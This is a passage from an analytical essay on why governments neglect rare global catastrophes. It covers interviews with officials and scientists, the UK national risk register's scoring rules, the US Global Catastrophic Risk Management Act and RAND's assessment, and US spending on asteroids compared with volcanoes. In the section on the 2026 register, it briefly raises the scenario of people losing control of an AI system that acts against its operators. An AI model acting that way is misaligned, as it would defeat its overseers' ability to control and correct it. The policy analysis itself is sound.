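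Silence can also mean politicians agree. "Stephanie", Willis's composite of four experienced Labour politicians, voted for Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008 but remembered little discussion of it. She thought the broad consensus might explain this, since politicians mostly talk about what they disagree about.

Politicians can stop keeping quiet about a risk within a few years. Willis and Steve Westlake later interviewed 15 sitting MPs about the period from 2018 to 2023. Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from ‘stealth’ to ‘pragmatism’* quotes Willis saying that politicians "no longer keep quiet about climate". Campaigners in the same study warned that many MPs might be offering only lip service. If so, MPs now voice in public the concern they once kept private, but they may be doing less than they say.

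It isn't clear how far this applies to other risks. Climate change was already a familiar political issue in 2016, and MPs, unlike civil servants, have to worry about voters. Nathan and Hyams's interviewees criticised existing arrangements frankly under pseudonyms, but nobody compared what each of them said with what their employer had published. The study therefore shows that some officials worry privately, but not how often they do so while their institutions stay silent.

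### How much sixteen interviews can show

Nathan and Hyams don't claim that their findings apply to policymakers in general. Even a random sample of 16 officials would have an 18.5% chance of missing a view held by a tenth of all officials (0.9¹⁶). Nathan and Hyams recruited through contacts, which probably favoured people with an interest in catastrophic risk. Two interviewees with UN experience supplied about a dozen of the quoted or paraphrased remarks, including those about turf battles and rival agencies, so the interviews are weak evidence that such rivalry is common.

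The interviews are also limited by their focus on artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Nathan and Hyams argue that because scepticism was common in both fields, it makes sense to treat the governance of catastrophic risks from new technology as a single problem. That is reasonable for new technologies, but volcanoes, asteroids and nuclear weapons are handled by different institutions, and the interviews can't show whether officials neglect those risks for the same reasons. Other researchers have interviewed UK civil servants about risk assessment more broadly.

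Covid-19 also makes the results harder to interpret. When asked about threats from future technology, a UK research-policy official interviewed early in the pandemic answered with lessons from the Covid response. Nathan and Hyams interviewed different people before and after the outbreak, so they can't separate its effect from differences between individuals. A large survey repeated after a shock would give better evidence of the shock's effect. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used this design, surveying 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, with the release of ChatGPT in between.

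People also tend to blame the system they work in. Interviewees named no new obstacles at the individual level but many opportunities for individuals to do good. They may have been right, since an unusually committed group would have fewer personal failings to report. But few people tell an interviewer that they misjudged a risk or never thought about it. Politicians talk in a similar way in public. At a congressional discussion of artificial intelligence in April 2026, Representative Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee holding it, said he had no faith "in this institution" to put sensible safeguards in place (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026).

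Outsiders give a less flattering account. In 2019 CSER published a report on why national governments struggle with catastrophic risks. Like the interviewees, CSER blamed short-term political incentives. It also blamed vested interests and four weaknesses of bureaucracies: slowness to adapt to new issues, poor risk management, lack of technical expertise and failure of imagination. Officials are unlikely to volunteer that they lack expertise or imagination. García Martínez's experience supports the point about expertise, at least among politicians, since 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with artificial intelligence. The CSER researchers had a professional interest of their own, because they recommended more scientific expertise in government.

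According to the University of Cambridge, the report offered governments 59 options, and former British defence secretary Des Browne urged leaders to act without waiting for structural reform. Nathan and Hyams also thought governments could fix accidental neglect without confronting powerful interests. Recchia and Belfield, two Cambridge researchers who wrote about the report, added that deeper political change usually comes only after a catastrophe, as several interviewees feared.

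Scientists also tend to place responsibility outside their own community, according to Nathan and Hyams (2022). For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, they interviewed 15 researchers in artificial intelligence and biotechnology, four-fifths of them in the United States. The researchers explained their field's behaviour mainly by money and careers. Many preferred building things and understanding how they work to thinking about policy, which one senior AI researcher found "boring and distressing".

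Many of the scientists had detailed views on policy but presented themselves as exceptions among indifferent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams suggest that scientists may care more than they admit to one another, or that the study may have attracted the few who care. The same uncertainty applies to the officials. If the first explanation is right, private concern is more common than people inside these institutions realise.

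The two studies together also suggest how a risk can become nobody's responsibility. Officials placed much of their hope in scientists, companies and funders. But a computer scientist said that colleagues knew someone would have to build institutions to control the technology and thought it was "somebody else's job". A biologist said that the field's problem was that "we can't get anyone else to govern us", not that it wanted to govern itself.

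## National risk registers and the United States catastrophic risk law

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks, usually ranked by likelihood and impact. Each listed risk is assigned to a particular department, which should make it harder for departments to leave it to one another. A risk that is not listed may have no department responsible for it, so the rules for choosing and scoring risks are important. The United Kingdom is a good country to study because it has published many of its rules.

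### How the UK makes its register

The British register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published an earlier description of its method, and the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) explains a more recent version.

Departments first put forward the most serious risks from their own lists. Under the earlier rules, a risk had to amount to a civil emergency or a serious threat to national security, and do considerable harm. It also needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody had the intent and the means. A cross-government group then checked whether a proposed risk would have consequences that other entries didn't cover.

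The department responsible for the risk next writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. It then estimates the chance that this scenario will happen at least once within a set period, now five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts.

The department also scores the scenario from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy, essential services and the environment. Officials combine these into one impact score, and outside experts and government specialists challenge the results. The likelihood bands and the scale for deaths are as follows:

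| Score | Chance within the time horizon | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Finally, officials plot each risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Under the earlier method, a risk's position helped them decide whether it needed its own plan or whether general emergency plans were enough.

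### How the time horizon and the scales affect a risk's rank

If a catastrophe has a yearly chance p, the chance that it happens at least once in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, that comes to 0.2% over two years, 0.5% over five years and 4.9% over fifty. On the UK's bands the same catastrophe would score 1, 2 or 3 for likelihood, depending only on the horizon. (The two-year figure is very slightly below 0.2%.)

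A register that listed only risks with at least a 1% chance of occurring within its horizon would exclude this catastrophe, which has a 0.1% chance each year, if the horizon were two or five years, but include it if the horizon were fifty. The UK's earlier threshold was much lower, at a hundredth of the catastrophe's annual probability, so the register would have included it, but with a low score.

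Short horizons are a bigger problem for risks that are growing. Suppose a new technology has no chance of causing a disaster for ten years and a 1% chance every year after that. The risk is 33% over fifty years but zero over two or five, so over those shorter periods it would fall below any threshold for inclusion.

The comparison also depends on how many people each risk would kill. Suppose the catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance would kill 7 million of a country's 70 million people. Its expected toll would be 7,000 deaths a year (7 million × 0.001), 350 times that of a type of accident that kills 20 people every year. But over five years, the catastrophe would score 5 for deaths and 2 for likelihood, while the accident would score 2 for deaths and 5 for likelihood. Adding or multiplying the scores would rank the two equally.

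The main cause is the death scale, which does not distinguish between disasters that kill more than 1,000 people. Each level represents about five times as many deaths as the one before, and extending the scale at that rate would put 7 million deaths at level 10. The entry threshold can also mislead. If the catastrophe's yearly chance were just under 1 in 100,000, the earlier rules would normally have excluded it, even though it would still cause about 70 expected deaths a year, more than three times as many as the accident.

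Nobody can measure the chance of such a catastrophe precisely, but even a very rough estimate can be good enough to rank it against the accident. The accident would be the larger risk only if the 0.1% figure were more than 350 times too high.

Boyd and Wilson made this argument more systematically in a 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They invented six risks with different probabilities and consequences, and ranked them by expected deaths. Then they varied four assumptions: whether to assess a challenging scenario or the worst case, whether to look one year or 50 years ahead, whether to discount future harm at 0% or 3% a year, and which decision rule to use. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses.

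At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death fifty years from now counts for less than a quarter of a death today. Discounting and longer horizons do little to change the ranking of two risks whose yearly odds stay the same, because they scale both risks almost equally. They matter more to the ranking when one risk lies mostly in the future, as with the hypothetical technology.

Boyd and Wilson also plotted their six risks on a matrix. Three landed close together in the high-priority corner, although one had 20 times the expected deaths of another. They recommend dropping the matrix and ranking risks by expected consequences, using scenarios, a time horizon and a discount rate agreed on beforehand.

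Invented risks can show that a ranking is fragile, but they can't show that real governments have ranked risks wrongly. To investigate that, Boyd and Wilson examined five countries' risk assessments and found that they omitted almost all global catastrophic and existential risks. Kevin Kohler examined nine for a separate report in 2023, with similar results. Norway's assessment mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the Earth by several degrees, but did not discuss the effects on the rest of the world.

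Boyd and Wilson estimate that several existential risks each cause more expected deaths a year than all the usual natural hazards combined. This holds even when counting only people alive today, so a government doesn't need to care especially about future generations to take these risks seriously. How much larger the expected deaths are depends on contested probabilities, but it is harder to dispute that they are larger, because even a small chance multiplied by the whole population gives a large number.

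The European Commission recommends that national risk assessments include any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of gross national income, and that they ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead. Boyd and Wilson point out that every global catastrophic risk would qualify.

### Criticism from civil servants and the House of Lords

Interviews with officials help explain why the UK adopted narrower rules. For a 2020 paper on British risk management, Sam Hilton, a research affiliate at CSER, and Caroline Baylon interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before Covid-19. Hilton presented the findings to a House of Lords committee in February 2021 in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*.

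Hilton identified three kinds of risk that the process tended to exclude: those more than two years away, those with very low probabilities, and those whose probability nobody could estimate well. In 2019 officials had shortened the horizon from five years to two and removed much of the longer-term thinking. The horizon has since returned to five years for accidents and natural hazards. Because of the probability threshold, officials also had to exclude some risks based on extremely speculative numbers.

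The threshold looks odd beside the standards the government sets for industry. Britain's safety regulator asks nuclear power stations to keep the yearly risk of death to any member of the public below 1 in 100,000. Hilton noted that some risks left out of the register have similar odds, could kill millions of people, and would be fairly cheap to prepare for.

Hilton's evidence suggests that officials choose worst-case scenarios partly to fit what the government can cope with. In 2011 the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that the true worst case for influenza was a transmissible bird flu that killed 60% of the people it infected. Planners considered this "almost unpreparable for" and used the 1918 influenza instead, because the health service could reasonably plan for it. That may be a sensible basis for buying hospital equipment, but officials then used the same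 scenarios to compare the size of different risks without accounting for this adjustment.

In the 2020 register, the financial crisis scenario appeared to be about 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates.

Officials also relied heavily on recent events. They added volcanic ash to the assessment in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011 disrupted air travel, although records of a much larger eruption in the 1780s were already available. Disinformation first appeared in the 2020 register, after false claims led to attacks on 5G phone masts. Both additions fit the pattern Nathan and Hyams's interviewees described, in which governments act after a disaster.

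Dividing the work between departments creates further problems. Interviewees worried that departments exaggerated or played down risks to change their priority. The central team that ran the assessment helped departments to understand their risks, but nobody at the centre checked whether they had adequate plans, so the quality of planning varied widely. Hilton praised the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which can adapt to different rates of sea-level rise. Elsewhere, some civil servants said that decision-makers wouldn't engage unless officials could point to a concrete, imminent risk.

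Twelve interviews are a small sample, and Hilton was not neutral, having worked for Lord Rees on the campaign to set up the committee that received the evidence. But much of the argument rests on published rules and scales that anyone can check. Hilton also acknowledged that British risk assessment was very good by international standards, and that publishing numerical estimates had exposed officials to criticism that more secretive governments avoid.

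The committee published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in 2021. Behr's *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?* summarised its conclusion that the UK's long-term risk planning was doubtful and the country was insufficiently prepared for a major threat. In the House of Lords (2023) debate on the report, the opening speaker recalled the official in charge of the assessment telling the committee that other governments regarded it as a "gold standard". The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks, but it expected influenza and thought that a coronavirus might kill up to 100 people. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died of COVID-19.

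Five years later, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Are we ready?* (2026), which called the government complacent. The committee found that most resilience plans were out of date because they dealt with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack, and not with several that happen together or set each other off.

In the version of the assessment method that the Covid-19 Inquiry published, officials noted which risks were linked but scored only single events. A nuclear winter would bring food shortages, collapsing trade and public disorder at the same time, so scoring each one separately will miss most of the danger.

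### What the latest register leaves out, and why

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic is among the most serious, with a catastrophic impact and a 5–25% chance within five years. The pandemic scenario no longer focuses on influenza and now involves an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill.

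Most of the new entries concern infrastructure and public services. They include failures of digital systems, attacks on data centres and water companies, damage to the gas network, disruption to the criminal justice system and interference in democracy. All could do serious harm, but none is a global catastrophe.

The register covers some existential risks in more detail than it used to. In 2021 Boyd and Wilson complained that it mentioned nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, and artificial intelligence only once in passing. The 2023 edition had an entry for nuclear miscalculation, in which a state launches a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes that an attack is coming. According to *Resisting the risks of nuclear mission creep* (2023), the register acknowledged that a limited nuclear war between two other states could damage the climate and cause famine.

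Yet the 2025 edition scored this risk at 4 for impact, below the 5 it gave an accident at a civil nuclear site. The register's scoring rules probably explain much of this difference, because they focus on harm within the UK even when the event happens abroad. A war that killed tens of millions of people overseas could therefore rank below an accident at home.

The government gives several reasons for leaving risks out, mainly that the register isn't supposed to be complete. Many different events would cut off power, fill hospitals or contaminate land, and a country can prepare for those consequences without listing every cause. This is a reasonable way to plan for most emergencies, and it provides some protection against risks that nobody has thought of.

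Using one plan for risks with similar consequences works less well when the disasters differ greatly in scale. Under the earlier rules, officials could exclude a risk because its impact resembled that of a more likely one. A pandemic that kills half the people it infects would have the same kinds of consequences as Covid-19, but plans for Covid-19 might fail completely if most nurses and lorry drivers stayed at home. A country that has lost one harvest can import food, but that won't work if harvests have failed everywhere.

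Another official reason for leaving such risks out is that the register has to be useful to local planners. The government writes it for emergency planners, businesses and charities, and much of the work falls to 38 local resilience forums in England, which bring together councils, emergency services and health providers. A planner in Norfolk can prepare for a coastal flood but can do very little about an asteroid or an uncontrolled AI system. Filling the register with such risks might make it less useful to the people who rely on it most. This is a good reason to put them in a second document, but they still need a plan.

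The UK government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which gradually wear down the economy, security or way of life. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Climate Change* (2025), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis said that the national risk register covers acute risks likely to occur in the next two to five years. A separate government document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 longer-term risks, including climate change, biodiversity loss, engineering biology and artificial intelligence.

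Some risks don't fit the distinction between acute and chronic. In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis replied, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the 2025 register already described AI as a chronic risk, and the guide to the 2026 edition still does. But a loss of control could be sudden, and would then need an emergency response. The guide requires the owners of acute risks to consider how AI might worsen those risks. This requirement covers AI-assisted cyberattacks better than it covers an AI system that acts against its operators.

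Secrecy explains some of the other gaps. In the Cabinet Office's 2023 register, the entry *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* disclosed in a footnote that there was a separate scenario for a nuclear attack on the UK. The entry also withheld the conventional attack's position on the matrix. Elsewhere, the government groups its most sensitive risks and publishes only their average scores. Publishing full details could show an enemy where the country is weak.

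Counting entries in the public register would miss the thought the British government has given to a nuclear attack on its own territory. A missing entry is weak evidence of indifference when officials have a strong reason to keep quiet. It is better evidence for risks such as asteroid impacts, which no enemy could exploit and which have no entry in the 2025 edition.

Governments can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment. In June, the MP Adrian Ramsay told the House of Commons that the government had released an intelligence assessment of ecosystem collapse only after Green Alliance made a freedom of information request, and then with parts blacked out (Hansard, 2026). New Zealand keeps its whole register secret. The register apparently covers 42 risks, but Boyd and Wilson could not check whether they include any of the largest. They accept that governments should withhold some sensitive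 details, but argue that a democracy should publish most of its register.

These assessment rules explain fairly well which risks get attention. Pandemics are frequent enough to score highly over five years, so they feature prominently. Very rare events fall below the minimum probability. For example, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of existential catastrophe from volcanic eruptions this century is about one in a million a year, a tenth of the minimum under the earlier rules. Risks from new technology have little past data and may lie mostly beyond the period assessed.

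But officials choose the rules and can change them. They shortened the horizon in 2019 and later lengthened it again for some risks, and they used a milder influenza scenario because the severe one seemed impossible to prepare for. The rules may therefore partly reflect what governments were already willing to deal with. They can still make unusual risks harder to raise, because a department has to argue against an established threshold as well as compete for money.

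### The US law of 2022

In 2022 the United States Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act with support from both parties. The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, to coordinate a study of the global catastrophic and existential risks facing the world in the next 30 years (Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues, 2024). Boyd and Wilson called the law world-leading and saw no good reason why other countries couldn't copy it.

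Over the longer horizon of 30 years, the catastrophe with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 3% chance of happening, six times its chance over the UK's five-year horizon. The hypothetical technology that becomes dangerous after ten years would have an 18% chance of causing a disaster within 30 years, compared with none within the UK's five.

Congress also defined existential risk in law, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" (quoted by Pielke, 2024, in *Global Existential Risks*). This is narrower than Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, because it leaves out a permanent collapse that some people survive. But the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk covers events that seriously harm or set back civilisation worldwide, so the assessment could still include such a collapse.

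Congress assigned the assessment to two named officials, so it is clear who is responsible for it. But Homeland Security doesn't control nuclear weapons policy or regulate AI companies, which limits its power to act on the results.

The research organisation RAND carried out the assessment, and the Department of Homeland Security published it in late October 2024. The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It examines each hazard's likelihood, potential consequences and causes, how uncertain the evidence is, and whether the risk will change over the next decade.

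The British government's documents treat the same six hazards very differently:

| Hazard in the US assessment | Treatment in the UK's public documents |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | A chronic risk, assessed outside the register |
| Asteroid and comet impacts | No entry in the 2025 register |
| Climate change | A chronic risk; the register lists floods, heatwaves and other effects |
| Nuclear war | The register lists a miscalculation between other states; a scenario for an attack on the UK is unpublished |
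| Severe pandemics | One of the highest-ranked risks in the register |
| Supervolcanoes | The 2025 register lists a volcanic eruption with a moderate impact |

RAND's researchers estimated likelihood and consequences only where they thought it feasible, while British officials could exclude a risk because they had too little evidence to assess it. The American approach seems better for risks from new technology, since policymakers need to know where data is lacking. But officials can't easily rank six hazards when some have no estimates.

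The researchers found that overall global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the coming decade. According to RAND's newsletter, the risks from supervolcanoes and from asteroids and comets should stay roughly constant. Any overall increase must therefore come from the other four hazards, all of which people can make better or worse. A register based mainly on past events would be slow to reflect this increase, because past frequencies, though a good guide to eruptions and impacts, are a poor guide to a technology that changes every year.

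The assessment's six hazards don't include solar geoengineering, ecosystem collapse from causes other than climate change, or unknown risks, all of which were among the gaps on Kemp and Rhodes's map of international rules. Choosing hazards in advance makes the work manageable, but risks outside the list can remain overlooked.

The completed assessment is stronger evidence of American concern than the Act alone, since agencies sometimes fail to write the reports that laws require. But commissioning one study is cheap for a department the size of Homeland Security, and a study protects people only if officials act on it.

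According to Boyd and Wilson, the Act also requires response plans to ensure people would still have basic necessities after a catastrophe. It is unclear how far the government had got with these plans by late 2026, or whether Congress had funded them. Food stocks, trained staff and a dedicated budget would be much better evidence of actual concern than the assessment.

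## Asteroids and large volcanic eruptions

Two of the six hazards in the American assessment, asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, are entirely natural. Large eruptions are much more likely than asteroid impacts, yet the US government spends nearly five times as much on asteroids, and probably more. Comparing the two can help show why governments neglect some rare disasters more than others.

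### How asteroid defence got its money

In July 1994 astronomers watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter and leave dark scars, some wider than the Earth. Four years later Congress told NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets that pass close to the Earth's orbit) at least one kilometre across. NASA met that target, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*. In 2005 Congress set the harder target of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020.

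This time NASA fell far short. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that the agency had found only about 45% by April 2025. A lack of money was a large part of the problem. For five years after the 2005 law, NASA spent less than $4 million a year on the search. The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* points out that this was less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel. Congress had passed the law without funding it, and for years its stated concern about asteroids exceeded its actual concern.

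Spending began to rise in 2010, when the White House proposed a fivefold increase. The Obama administration wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid, and later planned to move one into orbit around the Moon for them to study. NASA had to find a suitable asteroid for either mission.

In February 2013 an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people. SpacePolicyOnline credits the explosion with spurring interest in the threat from asteroids. It was a focusing event, but spending had begun to grow three years earlier. NASA opened a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, and officials justified it by citing a recommendation from the agency's auditors.

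In September 2022, in the first test of asteroid deflection, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and changed its orbit around a larger one. The project also suited the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which needed new work for its engineers. Congress began funding the project in 2017, before NASA had asked for the money.

Other countries take part through the UN's committee on the peaceful uses of outer space, and two UN-endorsed groups carry out most of the work. The International Asteroid Warning Network connects observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that might have to deflect an asteroid. In January 2025 astronomers calculated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a more than 1% chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. At that threshold NASA warns the rest of the US government and,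 as coordinator of the warning network, the UN. Further observations in February reduced the estimated chance to almost zero.

The warning system worked, but with very few people behind it. NASA's planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant in May 2025.

NASA's planetary defence programme has a large budget relative to its staff. NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) shows $296.7 million for planetary defence in 2024 and a request for $304.2 million in 2026. The same request would have cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. Most of the planetary defence money was for NEO Surveyor, an infrared telescope that will look for asteroids from space. Congress gave the telescope $300.0 million for 2026, more than the $266.3 million requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*.

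The administration spared the telescope again in its next request, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, and a House committee recommended $283.7 million for it, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). Protecting a programme while cutting nearly everything around it is good but not conclusive evidence of actual concern, because the administration may also have wanted to avoid wasting the money already spent on a half-built telescope.

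### The odds and the money compared

Michael Cassidy, a volcanologist at the University of Birmingham, and Lara Mani of CSER compared the two hazards in a 2022 commentary in *Nature*. They focused mainly on eruptions of magnitude 7, about a tenth the size of the super-eruptions that philosophers usually discuss. The last magnitude 7 eruption, at Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, killed an estimated 100,000 people locally and cooled the world by about a degree, which ruined harvests and led to famine and epidemics. Cassidy and Mani estimated that a similar eruption today would cost trillions of dollars.

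Their probability comes from ice cores, in which large eruptions leave spikes of sulphur. University of Birmingham's *Risk of volcano catastrophe 'a roll of the dice', say experts* reports 97 large eruptions over the past 60,000 years, or about one every 620 years. Cassidy and Mani used one in 625 years, twice the rate that scientists had previously assumed. Dividing 100 years by 625 gives 16%, hence their "one in six" chance per century. (The chance of at least one such eruption in a century is slightly lower, at 14.8%, because a century could have two.)

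Mani compared the eruption with a kilometre-wide asteroid, which would have a similar effect on the climate, and said the eruption was hundreds of times more likely than an asteroid or comet collision. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900, the yearly chance of a collision is between 1 in 125,000 and 1 in 560,000.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has $200.1 million for natural hazards in 2026, of which earthquakes take $95 million, according to Villafranca (2026) in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*. Coastal hazards take another $41.0 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). That leaves at most $64 million for volcanoes, and the real figure must be lower because landslides and other hazards share it. Cassidy told Eos, in *People Need to Think Bigger About Volcanic Catastrophes*, that volcanoes get "next to nothing", which is an exaggeration, at least for the United States.

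The table uses 2026 spending and adds Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe. *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, a series by the volcanologists Cassidy and Mani for the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Ord as putting the existential risk from volcanoes at 100 times that from asteroids and comets combined.

| | Large eruptions | Asteroids and comets | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of severe worldwide disruption | 1 in 625 for magnitude 7; about 1 in 1,250 on older estimates | 1 in 125,000 to 1 in 560,000 for objects about 1 km wide | University of Birmingham; asteroid range inferred from "hundreds of times" |
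| Yearly chance of existential catastrophe | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 100 million | Ord's estimates, from Sundaram and Mani and Cassidy and Mani, divided by 100 years |
| US federal spending in 2026 | At most $64 million | $304 million requested; about $338 million with the extra money for the telescope | Villafranca and Congressional Research Service; NASA and The Planetary Society |

By these figures, the US government spends at least 900 times as much per unit of probability on asteroids as on large volcanic eruptions, though the comparison is unfair to NASA in two ways.

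NASA spends most of its asteroid budget on finding smaller objects, which hit the Earth more often than kilometre-wide ones. Asteroid 2020 LD, which was between 50 and 200 metres wide, passed closer than the Moon in June 2020, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The auditors say that if it had hit, it could have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres from the impact. Such an impact would be a disaster, but not a global one unless it set off a larger catastrophe.

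The asteroid budget is also temporarily high. NASA projected that its planetary defence spending would fall from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81.0 million in 2028, once it had built the telescope. Excluding the telescope, the 2026 request was $38.0 million, which could be less than the USGS spends on volcanoes. Much of the difference in spending between the two hazards therefore comes from the telescope.

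The volcano figure also overstates the government's effort, because little of that money is for a global catastrophe. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2026) says the hazards programme's job is to study and warn of dangers that cause billions of dollars of damage across the United States each year. The advisory committee on the national volcano early warning system, NVEWSAC, found gaps in how the system ranks volcanoes, but the gaps it listed involve hazards such as mudflows and steam-driven explosions, which mostly threaten people nearby.

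The largest eruption of the century may well happen outside the United States. Since 1986 the USGS has helped other countries handle volcanic crises through a joint programme with the US Agency for International Development. In *Has Trump's downsizing hit the volcano warning program?*, Doyle (2025) reported doubts about the programme's future. The administration then asked Congress to cut the USGS natural hazards budget by 32% in 2027, and the House committee recommended a cut of 7%.

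### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argued in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that people systematically mismanage rare catastrophes. The title adapts the phrase "tragedy of the commons", which describes how people who share a resource, such as a fishery, can ruin it because each gains by taking more. Communities often learn from experience to prevent this, but they may never get a second chance after a rare global catastrophe. Wiener thinks that possibility is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty about the odds.

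One of the three causes of neglect he gives is that people judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Another is numbing. People respond strongly to one identifiable victim, but their concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even shrink as that number rises. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) similarly argues that people have no emotional memories of existential risks.

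Wiener's last cause is weak deterrence. Officials and companies usually take care partly because courts, voters or insurers will punish them if they don't. That threat doesn't deter them from risking a catastrophe that would destroy those institutions, because nobody would be left to punish them.

All three fit large eruptions reasonably well. Tambora erupted more than two centuries ago, few people could picture a famine on several continents, and ministers don't expect a volcanic winter to lose them an election. Even volcanologists had paid little attention. Mani told Eos that "this risk is not being talked about by our own field" and that philosophers had written the worst-case scenarios she read.

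But the same causes should apply to large asteroid impacts, which are even rarer. No large impact has killed people in recorded history, one would kill just as many, and the survivors would be no better able to hold anyone responsible. Wiener's theory may help explain why both hazards get little money (planetary defence took 1.2% of NASA's budget in 2024), but it can't explain why asteroids get more than eruptions.

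Rarity does not always make people underestimate a danger. In a review of cognitive biases, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a 1978 experiment in which people greatly overestimated how often rare causes of death occur. This mechanism depends on whether examples come to mind, and films or news reports can supply them without a disaster.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. With asteroids it looks more like the reverse. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, six in ten Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Only 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon, according to The Space Review. Planetary scientists were slow to support NEO Surveyor, which an advisory group of specialists blamed on the scientists' low opinion of applied science. This doesn't quite refute Wiener, because the scientists were choosing between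 research projects, and many of them may have worried about asteroids while still preferring to send a probe to Mars.

### What asteroids have that volcanoes lack

The other common explanations do better or worse depending on whether they separate the two hazards.

Vivid images don't explain very well why governments treat the two risks differently. People saw the scars that impacts left on Jupiter in 1994 and two Hollywood films about asteroids in 1998, but they also know about Pompeii and often see real eruptions on television. The footage may even do harm if people conclude from it that eruptions are local events that a country can survive by relocating a few villages, whereas images of asteroids nearly always show the end of the world.

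A lack of opponents also doesn't explain why governments treat asteroids and large eruptions differently, since nobody is in favour of either. It may explain why efforts to reduce the risk from asteroids have met less political resistance than efforts to limit nuclear weapons or fossil fuels, because no industry profits from asteroids and no country wants to be hit by one.

Measurability is a more promising explanation. Congress could ask NASA to find 90% of a particular class of objects and then check its progress. The share found rose from 24% in 2014 to 45% in 2025, and since 2022 Congress has required a report every year until NASA reaches the target. Astronomers can also calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead, so they could give the exact day on which 2024 YR4 might hit. Volcanologists can't predict the day of the next magnitude 7 eruption or which volcano will produce it. They have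 located only a handful of the 97 large eruptions recorded in the ice cores, and only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had a seismometer nearby.

Another difference is that NASA can push an asteroid off course if it has enough warning, while nobody knows how to stop an eruption. However, Congress ordered both asteroid searches long before NASA tested deflection in 2022, and most of the growth in spending also came before the test. If having a remedy helped asteroids get government attention, it must have been because deflection seemed feasible, since nobody had yet shown that it worked.

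How governments treat different parts of the asteroid problem is better evidence for tractability. CSER found reasonable international arrangements for detecting asteroids and planning to deflect them, but little preparation for surviving an impact. The main global effects of an impact would be cooling and damaged infrastructure, much as after a super-eruption or a nuclear war. So governments neglect the problem that asteroids and volcanoes share, which is how to feed people when harvests fail. They do more about detecting and deflecting asteroids, where a space agency has something to build.

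So it matters whether an agency wants the job. From 1998 to 2009 the asteroid search had a measurable target, two popular films and no opponents, yet NASA spent only about $4 million a year on it. Funding rose when the search became useful to the astronaut programme. I think this is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the hazard had hardly changed.

Even then, only some parts of NASA wanted the task. Its science managers judged NEO Surveyor against missions of pure exploration, and planetary defence competed for money with projects such as returning rock samples from Mars. An internal study of the office's problems, drafted in 2023, was never released because its authors expected senior managers to object.

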